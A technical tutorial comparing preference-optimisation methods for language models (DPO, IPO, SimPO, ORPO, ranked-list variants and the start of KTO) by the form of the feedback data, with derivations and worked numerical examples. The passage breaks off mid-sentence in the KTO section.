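# Choosing between DPO, KTO and other preference methods by the form of the feedback data

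## The common objective and the forms of feedback

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which the model learns from judgements of its responses. It usually follows pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation makes responses that people (or models standing in for them) judge to be good more likely, and responses they judge to be bad less likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that when the feedback consists of comparisons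 between two responses, one classification loss can replace both steps. Many related methods have followed. One of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), needs no comparisons and is designed for responses that have each been marked good or bad.

Which of these methods a developer can use depends first on the form of the feedback. DPO cannot use thumbs-up clicks on single responses as they stand, because its loss needs two responses to the same prompt. It needs two because the mathematics shared by DPO, KTO and most of their relatives includes a term that is hard to compute. The term depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels when a method compares two responses to the same prompt. A method that uses one response at a time has to handle the term another way.

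A prompt, x, is the text the model receives, and a response, y, is the text it produces. The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model.

### One judgement, four records

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A recommends six minutes and a cold water bath. Response B recommends twelve minutes and adds a friendly paragraph about choosing eggs. An annotator judges A to be good and B to be poor. There are four common ways to store that judgment.

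| Form | What goes into the file | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | The prompt, A and B, with A marked as better | The order of A and B | The size of the gap, and whether either response is any good |
| Binary labels | The prompt and A, desirable; the prompt and B, undesirable | Whether each response is acceptable | The order of responses that share a label |
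| Scalar ratings | The prompt and A, 4.5; the prompt and B, 2 | Level, order and distance | Little, if raters use the scale consistently |
| Place in a ranked list | The prompt and four responses, A first and B third | The order of all four | Distances, and whether any response is any good |

The comparison in the first row doesn't record whether either response is good. If the annotator had compared B with a response that recommends forty minutes, B would have won, and the record would look exactly like the one in which A wins, even though both responses were bad. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that both responses may also be better than what the model currently writes, in which case training on the pair lowers the probability of a good response. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025)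 adds that a pair treats slight and strong preferences the same and ignores every other good response to the prompt.

Binary labels don't show which of two desirable responses is better, so if A and a seven-minute answer are both labeled desirable, the data doesn't rank them. But each label applies to a single response, so a product that shows users one response at a time can collect this data. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that it is more abundant, cheaper and faster to gather than comparisons.

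Scalar ratings can be turned into labels, pairs or rankings afterwards. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warn that single scores may miss small differences between responses and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge changes. They also had GPT-4 judge the same answers in both forms. On first-turn questions, the two sets of verdicts agreed 97% of the time when neither was a tie. Agreement fell to 70% when ties were included, with verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places counted as ties. So the two forms give much the same information about clear cases but differ more on close ones. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) allows for close cases when it checks ratings against direct comparisons of the same responses, by converting each pair of ratings into a preference for one response, a preference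 for the other, or "equal".

Ranked lists extend the paired comparison. The usual statistical model for them, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The top response is chosen from the whole list, the second from what remains, and so on. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write the probability of a ranking as a product of fractions, one for each choice. The numerator is the exponentiated reward of the chosen response, and the denominator is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all responses still available. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves each fraction unchanged, so the probability of a ranking, like that of a paired comparison, depends only on the differences between rewards.

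The form of a dataset depends on both the kind of judgement and the number of responses that share a prompt. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), which adapts one loss to three kinds of feedback, uses the usual layouts: one pair per prompt for comparisons, a single prompt-response-label triple for binary feedback, and a group of N scored responses per prompt for scalar feedback. Scalar ratings can also arrive one response at a time, and the mathematics for single responses is very different from that for groups.

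### The objective and its solution

RLHF, DPO and many of their successors start from the same goal. Let r(x, y) be the reward, a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

> expected reward of the policy's responses − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

averaged over prompts. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is simplest to build it up from the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's probability for it. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms: a log-ratio of +1 nat means that the policy is 2.72 times as likely as the reference model to produce the response, and a log-ratio of 0 means no change. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from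 the policy. It is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise, and beta is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of drift.

Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Even if the scores were perfect, this would be a poor model because it would give the same response to a prompt every time. The scores are also imperfect. Rafailov and colleagues note that a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from the reference model ends up being optimized for unreliable scores.

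This problem has an exact solution, and *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives a short derivation. Treat the probability of each response as an unknown, with the constraint that all of them sum to one, and attach a Lagrange multiplier to the constraint. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives a log-ratio equal to r(x, y)/beta plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiate, and the constant becomes whatever factor makes the probabilities sum to one:

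> optimal policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

The objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) over all possible responses y.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With beta at 0.1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, Z(x) is 2.79, and the optimal policy's probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The response with the highest reward goes from least likely to most likely, but the other two remain possible.

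Now take logarithms and rearrange:

> r(x, y) = beta × log-ratio + beta × log Z(x)

Most of what follows depends on this equation, which expresses the reward of a response through the probabilities of the policy that is optimal for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues call the first term, beta times the log-ratio, the implicit reward. Any policy, trained or not, has an implicit reward for every response. Ethayarajh and colleagues rearrange the equation so that the implicit reward of the optimal policy equals the true reward minus beta log Z(x). In the toy case, beta log Z(x) is 0.103, so the implicit rewards of −0.103, −0.003 and +0.097 are each 0.103 below the true reward.

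That gap depends only on the prompt. Adding 1 to all three rewards, as a generous rater might, multiplies Z(x) by about 22,000 but does not change the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

### Two responses or one

Nobody can compute the sum Z(x) for a real model, because it runs over every possible sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model writes in). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, responses of just 100 tokens give 10⁵⁰⁰ terms, each of which needs its own reward.

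Estimating Z(x) by sampling is often impractical when beta is small. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/beta) over responses drawn from the reference model, and dividing by a small beta before exponentiating makes rare, very good responses dominate that average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards followed a standard normal distribution and beta were 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Under those assumptions, the average depends on responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, and no feasible sample would contain one.

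The difficulty of estimating Z(x) depends on the rewards, though. If every response scores either 0 or 1, Z(x) equals 1 − p + p × exp(1/beta), where p is the share of the reference model's responses that score 1. A rough estimate of p is enough, at least when p is not tiny. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which trains models towards a filtered version of their own base distribution, compared a partition function estimated from 4 samples per problem with one computed in advance from 128, and found no clear advantage for the larger sample. Its weights come from a filter and not from exponentiated scores, so the result doesn't contradict the 10⁴⁰ figure.

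With two responses to one prompt the whole problem goes away. Write the rearranged equation once for each response and subtract:

> r(x, A) − r(x, B) = beta × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B)

The term beta log Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. DPO puts this difference in rewards into a model of how people choose between two responses. REBEL, a related method for scored responses, fits it directly to the difference between the two ratings. The cancellation therefore requires two responses to the same prompt, but the feedback can be either a preference or a score.

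With one response, the term beta log Z(x) stays, and a method has to approximate it, learn it or compute it. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, takes the model that generated the data as the reference and shows that the term equals the average reward of that model's responses plus beta times the KL divergence from it to the optimal policy. This identity helps in judging the approximations. Some methods keep only the average reward, which *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses. Others use a constant. Zhang notes that the practical loss sets the term to 1/2 in SPPO and to zero in GPO.

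Dropping the KL part of beta log Z(x) can cause a large error. With 0/1 rewards, beta at 0.1 and a prompt that the reference model gets right half the time, the average reward is 0.5 but beta log Z(x) is 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), which learns Z(x) with a network, reports a much smaller gap. Beta times the KL divergence stayed below 0.004 throughout training, so beta log Z(x) was close to the share of correct responses. The gap is smaller because *Beyond Normalization* measures the divergence between successive policies, which small updates keep close together, whereas the 0.93 is for a policy that reaches the optimum in one step.

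Matrenok and colleagues compute the term exactly by first transforming the rewards so that their distribution is known. KTO replaces the term with a reference point, a level above which a response counts as a gain.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same divide in terms of the loss, which can be pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt. A pointwise objective scores each response on its own. Because the terms describe losses rather than data, a developer who has pairs can still train with a pointwise objective, as the paper does to compare the two. Using a pairwise objective is harder when a prompt has only one response, because there is no second score to subtract.

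### A numerical example

Later sections use the same example numbers for every method. Beta is 0.1. Partway through training, the better of two responses has a log-ratio of +2 nats and the worse one has −3. Later, both log-ratios have fallen by 10 nats, to −8 and −13.

| | Better response | Worse response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, before | +2 | −3 | 5 |
| Implicit reward, before | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
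| Log-ratio, after both fall by 10 nats | −8 | −13 | 5 |
| Implicit reward, after | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0.5 |

Before the fall, the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the better response and about a twentieth as likely to write the worse one. Afterwards, it is only about 1/3,000 as likely as the reference model to write even the better response. The gap is unchanged, so a pairwise objective gives both situations the same loss, while a pointwise objective gives them different losses unless its reference point falls by the same amount. The 10 nats (1.0 in implicit reward) are a prompt offset, a part of the score that both responses share and that contains no information about which is better.

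Spread over a response of 200 tokens, a fall of 10 nats is only 0.05 nats per token, which makes each token about 5% less likely. Matrenok and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that methods that train on relative signals often lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and that the lost probability moves to responses outside the data.

This is in tension with the proof that prompt-only terms are harmless. The proof concerns rewards for all possible responses, and a policy's probabilities over all of them must sum to one, which fixes the offset. But a real dataset covers only two of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses to a prompt, so training on that pair can lower the probability of both while raising that of a third response nobody has judged.

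### Where the responses come from

Offline data consists of responses collected before training, from any model or person. On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the policy during training and then judged by a reward model, an automatic check or a person. PPO in its usual form needs on-policy data. The rearranged equation holds for every response, whatever its origin, so DPO and other methods that fit it can use either kind.

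In the original DPO recipe, developers sample both responses from the SFT model and have people compare them. Many developers instead reuse a public dataset of responses from other models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the preferred responses in that dataset, which narrows the mismatch between the reference model and the models that produced the data. Raheja and Pochhi, summarising earlier theory, report that offline comparison methods need data covering the responses of every policy that training might reach, whereas on-policy methods need data covering only those of the best policy. Training can also be more or less on-policy. Zhang describes large systems that generate responses with checkpoints several steps old.

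Much of the comparative evidence on preference methods uses one offline dataset, *UltraFeedback*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing collections and drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Bard to the small open models Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. This produced 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored the four responses to each prompt together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate pass, it critiqued each response individually and gave it an overall score.

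UltraFeedback was therefore collected as scalar scores, and researchers who want pairs or binary labels derive them from those scores. Four responses per prompt allow six pairs, or about 384,000 in all. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, and tied scores would explain the difference. On one test of human preferences, a reward model trained on the overall scores picked the preferred response 62.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for one trained on the four-aspect scores. Cui and colleagues suggest that the four-aspect scores did better because they are more detailed and because GPT-4 could see the competing responses while assigning them. No person scored any of the responses, and a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone matched human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

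### How studies measure the result

Most studies report a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. The win rate is 50% when the baseline is equally good. Win rates from two papers are comparable only if the prompts, the baseline and the judge all match.

AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose. The length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length, which narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

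*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 real user queries. A judge model compares each response with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 twice, swapping their order the second time.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades every answer out of 10, and the score is the average over the 160 turns. Of the three benchmarks, it is the worst at telling models apart. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues could confidently separate 22.6% of pairs with MT-Bench and 87.4% with Arena-Hard.

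GPT-4 is a reasonable stand-in for human judges. Zheng and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied verdicts, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But GPT-4 also scored UltraFeedback, so if a model trained on that dataset improves on these three benchmarks, part of the gain may come from fitting GPT-4's particular preferences.

Responses to GSM8K problems can be scored without such a judge. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced this set of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, which were commissioned from human writers, with 1,000 held back for testing. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of arithmetic, and a response counts as correct if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is flawed.

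## Paired comparisons and DPO

Subtracting one response's reward from another's removes log Z(x), but annotators report only which response they prefer. To train on those choices, DPO links each one to a difference in reward using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning the outcomes of contests into ratings.

### From a choice to a loss

In the Bradley-Terry model, a response's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two exponentiated rewards:

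> P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) leaves only the difference in rewards:

> P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the randomness to which annotator is chosen, so a probability of 80% means that 80% of people would pick A.

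RLHF trains its reward model with this formula, by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. DPO fits the same formula but first replaces each reward with beta × log-ratio + beta × log Z(x). Exponentiating turns that sum into a product:

> P(A preferred to B) = exp(beta × log-ratio of A) × Z(x)^beta / [exp(beta × log-ratio of A) × Z(x)^beta + exp(beta × log-ratio of B) × Z(x)^beta]

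The factor Z(x)^beta appears in all three terms and cancels, which leaves

> P(A preferred to B) = σ(beta × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B))

These log-ratios belong to the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts it until the formula fits the recorded choices. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

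> DPO loss = −log σ(margin)
>
> margin = beta × (log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of dispreferred response)

Computing the DPO loss for a pair takes four numbers, the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so DPO can substitute the implicit reward for an explicit one without losing generality.

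In the running example, the log-ratios are +2 and −3 and beta is 0.1, so the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The modelled probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. When both log-ratios later fall by 10 nats, the margin, probability and loss stay the same.

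The gradient doesn't correct the fall either. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, and it weights both pushes by

> beta × σ(−margin)

The second factor is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 in the example, where the margin is 0.5. If the model preferred the wrong response, with a margin of −0.5, it would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a pair keeps pushing the two responses apart throughout training.

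### Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO's loss falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens. It falls by the same amount whether the preferred response's log-probability rises by 5 nats while the rejected one's stays the same, or the preferred one's drops by 10 while the rejected one's drops by 15. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio but doesn't keep each response's own probability near its starting value.

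The probability of the preferred response can fall even though every DPO step includes a term to raise it. That term acts on the same parameters as the term that lowers the rejected response, so if the two responses are alike, lowering one tends to lower the other.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced the fall in the preferred response's probability in about the simplest possible setting. They asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, with a single token as the answer. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on that one prompt. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run, across three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the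 tokens whose probability rose.

Researchers had previously attributed this effect to limited model capacity, the presence of many training examples or the preceding SFT stage. Training on one prompt with one-token answers rules out interference between examples, and Razin and colleagues saw similar results in models that had skipped SFT. They instead attribute the effect to the vectors that represent tokens in the model. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state, the model's internal representation of the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector, which removes whatever the two vectors have in common.

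An invented example shows how training on the preference for "No" over "Never" can raise the score of "Yes". Each response has two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for brevity: "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). One step in the direction "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1), changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most.

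For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score. They add up the hidden states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. In real datasets, including UltraFeedback, pairs with high scores contributed most to the fall in the probability of preferred responses. Other similarity measures, such as token overlap, did not identify those pairs.

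Whether the fall in the preferred response's probability does harm depends on which responses gain probability. A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. But Razin and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that DPO makes both chosen and rejected responses much less likely on held-out test data too.

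One common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, equal to a small weight times the negative log-probability of the preferred response. With a weight of 0.1, a 10-nat fall in that log-probability adds 1.0 to the loss, about twice the 0.47 that the pair contributes. The SFT term is pointwise, so it changes with a prompt offset, which cancels out of the pairwise term. In the refusal experiment, however, removing the pairs with high CHES scores worked better than adding an SFT term. This result favours checking the data first, particularly when many pairs consist of two near-identical responses.

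### Where Bradley-Terry fits badly

If every annotator prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred has to reach 100%, which requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of beta, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model has no effect on that pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised this objection to DPO and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as an alternative.

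They start from a family of objectives that maximise some increasing function of the probability that the policy's response wins a comparison, minus a KL penalty with coefficient tau. When Bradley-Terry holds, DPO corresponds to the log-odds function, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit. Going from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning adds 0.4, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO uses the probability itself, which stops at 1. The loss for one pair becomes a squared error:

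> IPO loss = (log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of dispreferred response − 1/(2 × tau))²

With tau at 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats, so the running example has an IPO loss of zero. If the gap were 12 nats, the gradient would narrow it. When annotators disagree, each verdict for A sets a target of +5 and each verdict for B sets a target of −5, and the best fit is the average of these targets.

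| Share of annotators who prefer A | Best gap under DPO, beta = 0.1 | Best gap under IPO, tau = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 62% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

The regularisation strengths in the two columns aren't equal, because beta and tau weigh the penalty against rewards on different scales. The important result is in the last two rows, where the DPO gap grows sharply while the IPO gap barely changes.

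Unanimity can also easily arise by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree on A about half the time. Many datasets record only one verdict per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous. In practice, the problem is milder than the table suggests, because the model fits thousands of pairs with the same parameters and training stops long before any gap becomes infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a defence, and their experiments compare IPO with DPO only on small artificial problems. They also suggest that RLHF may suffer less because its separate reward model usually underfits, which keeps its rewards finite.

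*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target may be too small to reverse a wrong ordering. If the reference model gives the worse response 8 nats more log-probability than the better one, an IPO policy that hits its 5-nat target exactly still gives the worse response 3 nats more. IPO also does not stop the fall in probabilities. Its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues found similar drops when they repeated their single-token experiments with IPO.

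The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so developers tend to discard close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses, and Qwen2, whose developers paired the best and worst of several samples. Discarding pairs wastes judgements that somebody paid for, and Chen and colleagues tested two older statistical models that give ties a probability.

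The Rao-Kupper model assumes that annotators cannot perceive reward differences below some threshold. A wins with probability σ(margin − threshold), B wins with probability σ(−margin − threshold), and otherwise they tie. With the threshold at log 3, or 1.10, equally good responses tie half the time. At the running example's margin of 0.5, the preferred response wins 35% of the time, loses 17% and ties 48%. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives 32%, 19% and 49% at the same margin. Both models use only the difference in rewards, so log Z(x) cancels as in DPO. On a pair labelled as a tie, the loss drives the margin towards zero.

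Chen and colleagues ran translation and summarisation experiments. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence, scored them with an automatic metric, and took the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tie. When they gave the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, results got worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions could use the same pairs without that loss. Ties also kept the trained models closer to the reference model, even under ordinary DPO. This makes sense because the best gap for a 50–50 pair is zero, so the policy should keep the reference model's ratio between the two responses. No annotator declared any of these ties. The researchers chose them by metric score for translation, and for summarisation they took the pair with the smallest margin under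 a DPO-trained model. The evidence is therefore about near-equal pairs, and people might call a tie for other reasons.

**Slight and large preferences.** Bradley-Terry has no separate measure of how strongly someone prefers a response. It estimates strength from agreement, but people can agree on a slight preference. If two answers are identical except that one misspells a word, nearly everyone picks the correct one, and the model assigns a large difference in reward to a trivial difference in quality. IPO limits this problem but does not remove it, since a unanimous pair gets the full 5-nat target whether the flaw is a misspelling or a dangerous instruction.

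A developer can account for the degree of agreement among annotators only when several of them have judged each pair. If eight out of ten prefer A to B, the developer can include the pair in the DPO loss in both orders, with a weight of 0.8 for A over B and 0.2 for B over A. The loss for that pair is then lowest at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39.

**Annotators who contradict each other.** Suppose three people rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because the reward differences around it must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The best Bradley-Terry fit makes all three rewards equal, so DPO's loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's probability ratios between the three responses. For such cases, Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning,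 which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, instead of fitting a reward.

Stable disagreement between groups can be invisible in paired data. If half the annotators rank the responses A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise preferences cannot in general identify different types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In this example, a handful of complete rankings would show the two groups.

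### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) need the same preference pairs as DPO but no reference model. They therefore help when memory is short, but not when a developer has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token:

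> SimPO loss = −log σ(beta × average log-probability of preferred response − beta × average log-probability of dispreferred response − gamma)

The constant gamma is the margin by which the preferred response should lead. For example, the preferred response might have an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected response −1.2. With beta at 2.5 and gamma at 1, both within the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend, the expression in brackets is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. The preferred response is ahead, but by only half the required margin. Gamma is the same for every pair, so the required margin is the same whether the preference is slight or strong. Meng and colleagues found that response quality improved as gamma increased, then declined.

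Meng and colleagues chose SimPO's reward, the average log-probability of a response's tokens, because it resembles the quantity that guides generation, rather than deriving it from the KL-penalised objective. The reference model plays no part in generation. They found that under DPO the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs, since a response can gain probability relative to the reference model and still be less likely than the rejected one. Averaging over tokens matters because longer responses have lower total log-probability. Without it, training had to inflate the probability of long preferred responses, and the models drifted towards longer, lower-quality text.

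*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory SimPO saves at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or one to two bytes per parameter. But DPO on a fixed dataset can avoid most of that memory use too. The reference model never changes, so a developer can run it once over all the pairs, store two numbers for each pair, and unload it before training. Compared with this setup, SimPO saves only the computation for that one pass.

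Removing the reference model also removes the explicit constraint on drift, and the guide warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. Meng and colleagues report that the KL divergence stayed low in practice, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of large models.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, go further and merge preference training with SFT. They start from an experiment in which they fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses from a public set of dialogue comparisons. The rejected responses became more likely by about as much as the preferred ones, because SFT had taught the model the general style of the dialogues, which both kinds of response share. DPO also moves the two likelihoods together, but it lowers them.

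ORPO keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty on the rejected response:

> ORPO loss = SFT loss on preferred response − lambda × log σ(log(odds of preferred response / odds of dispreferred response))

The odds are P / (1 − P), where P is the exponential of the average log-probability per token. For the two responses above, P is 0.37 and 0.30, the odds are 0.58 and 0.43, and the penalty before weighting is 0.55. Hong and colleagues set lambda between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At 0.1, the penalty adds about 0.06 to an SFT loss of 1.0 per token, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild correction. The SFT term makes the loss rise if both responses become less likely.

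SimPO has no such term. If the average log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, its loss does not change. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, propose a reference-free loss to address this. One term rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Another penalises very low probabilities for individual tokens in the rejected response because, they argue, rejected text often contains sound grammar and partly correct reasoning. The part of the loss that separates the two responses drops to zero once the gap is wide enough, so unlike DPO, it stops pushing them further apart. Afanasyev and Iov report better results than DPO and SimPO with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. However, they set SimPO's target margin to 0.2, while Meng and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 1.5, so the comparison may overstate SLIME's advantage over SimPO.

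### Ranked lists

DPO extends to rankings with almost no change. Rafailov and colleagues put the same expression for the reward into the Plackett-Luce model, which gives the probability of a ranking as a product of fractions, one for each successive choice. Z(x)^beta cancels from every fraction. With two responses, the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose an annotator ranks three responses, and their log-ratios, from best to worst, are +2, 0 and −3. With beta at 0.1, the exponentiated implicit rewards are 1.22, 1 and 0.74. The probability of the ranking is 1.22/2.96 × 1/1.74 = 0.24, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 1.44. If the three implicit rewards were equal, each of the six possible rankings would have a probability of 0.17, for a loss of 1.79.

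Many developers split a ranked list of responses into pairs. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and in one experiment Rafailov and colleagues turned four completions per prompt into six pairs. Splitting need not require extra computation, because their published code takes each response's log-probability as a single number and then forms pairs from those numbers.

Splitting the ranking into pairs does change what the loss measures. For the three responses above, the pairwise losses are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.47, or 1.63 in total, against 1.44 for the full ranking. The total is higher because the pairwise loss treats the three verdicts as independent, and so assigns probability to cycles, which no ranking can produce. Three responses have eight possible sets of pairwise verdicts, of which only six are rankings. Four responses have 64, of which 24 are rankings. The pairwise loss also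 counts verdicts as new evidence when the others already imply them, such as A beating C when A beats B and B beats C.

Splitting rankings into pairs also gives more weight to prompts with more responses. A prompt with eight ranked responses produces 28 pairs and a prompt with two produces one, so the first counts 28 times as much unless the developer divides each prompt's loss by its number of pairs.

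Pooling pairs from many annotators causes a more serious loss, because the pool no longer records which verdicts came from the same person. For the two camps that rank A-B-C and C-B-A, Bradley-Terry fitted to their pairs makes all three rewards equal. Plackett-Luce fitted to the complete rankings gives B a reward about 0.35 higher than the others, because B wins half of the successive choices it takes part in, while A and C each win a third. Even so, one reward per response cannot represent two camps. A developer who wants to recover them has to keep the rankings whole and fit a model with more than one type of annotator.

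## Binary labels and KTO

When a prompt has only one judged response, there is no second reward to subtract, so beta log Z(x) stays in the equation that links the response's reward to its log-ratio. A response with a log-ratio of +2 nats could therefore be better or worse than the policy's usual answer to that prompt.

Suppose correct responses score 1, wrong ones score 0, and beta is 0.1. The reference model answers a hard prompt correctly 1% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time. The formula for the optimal policy gives these log-ratios, in nats:

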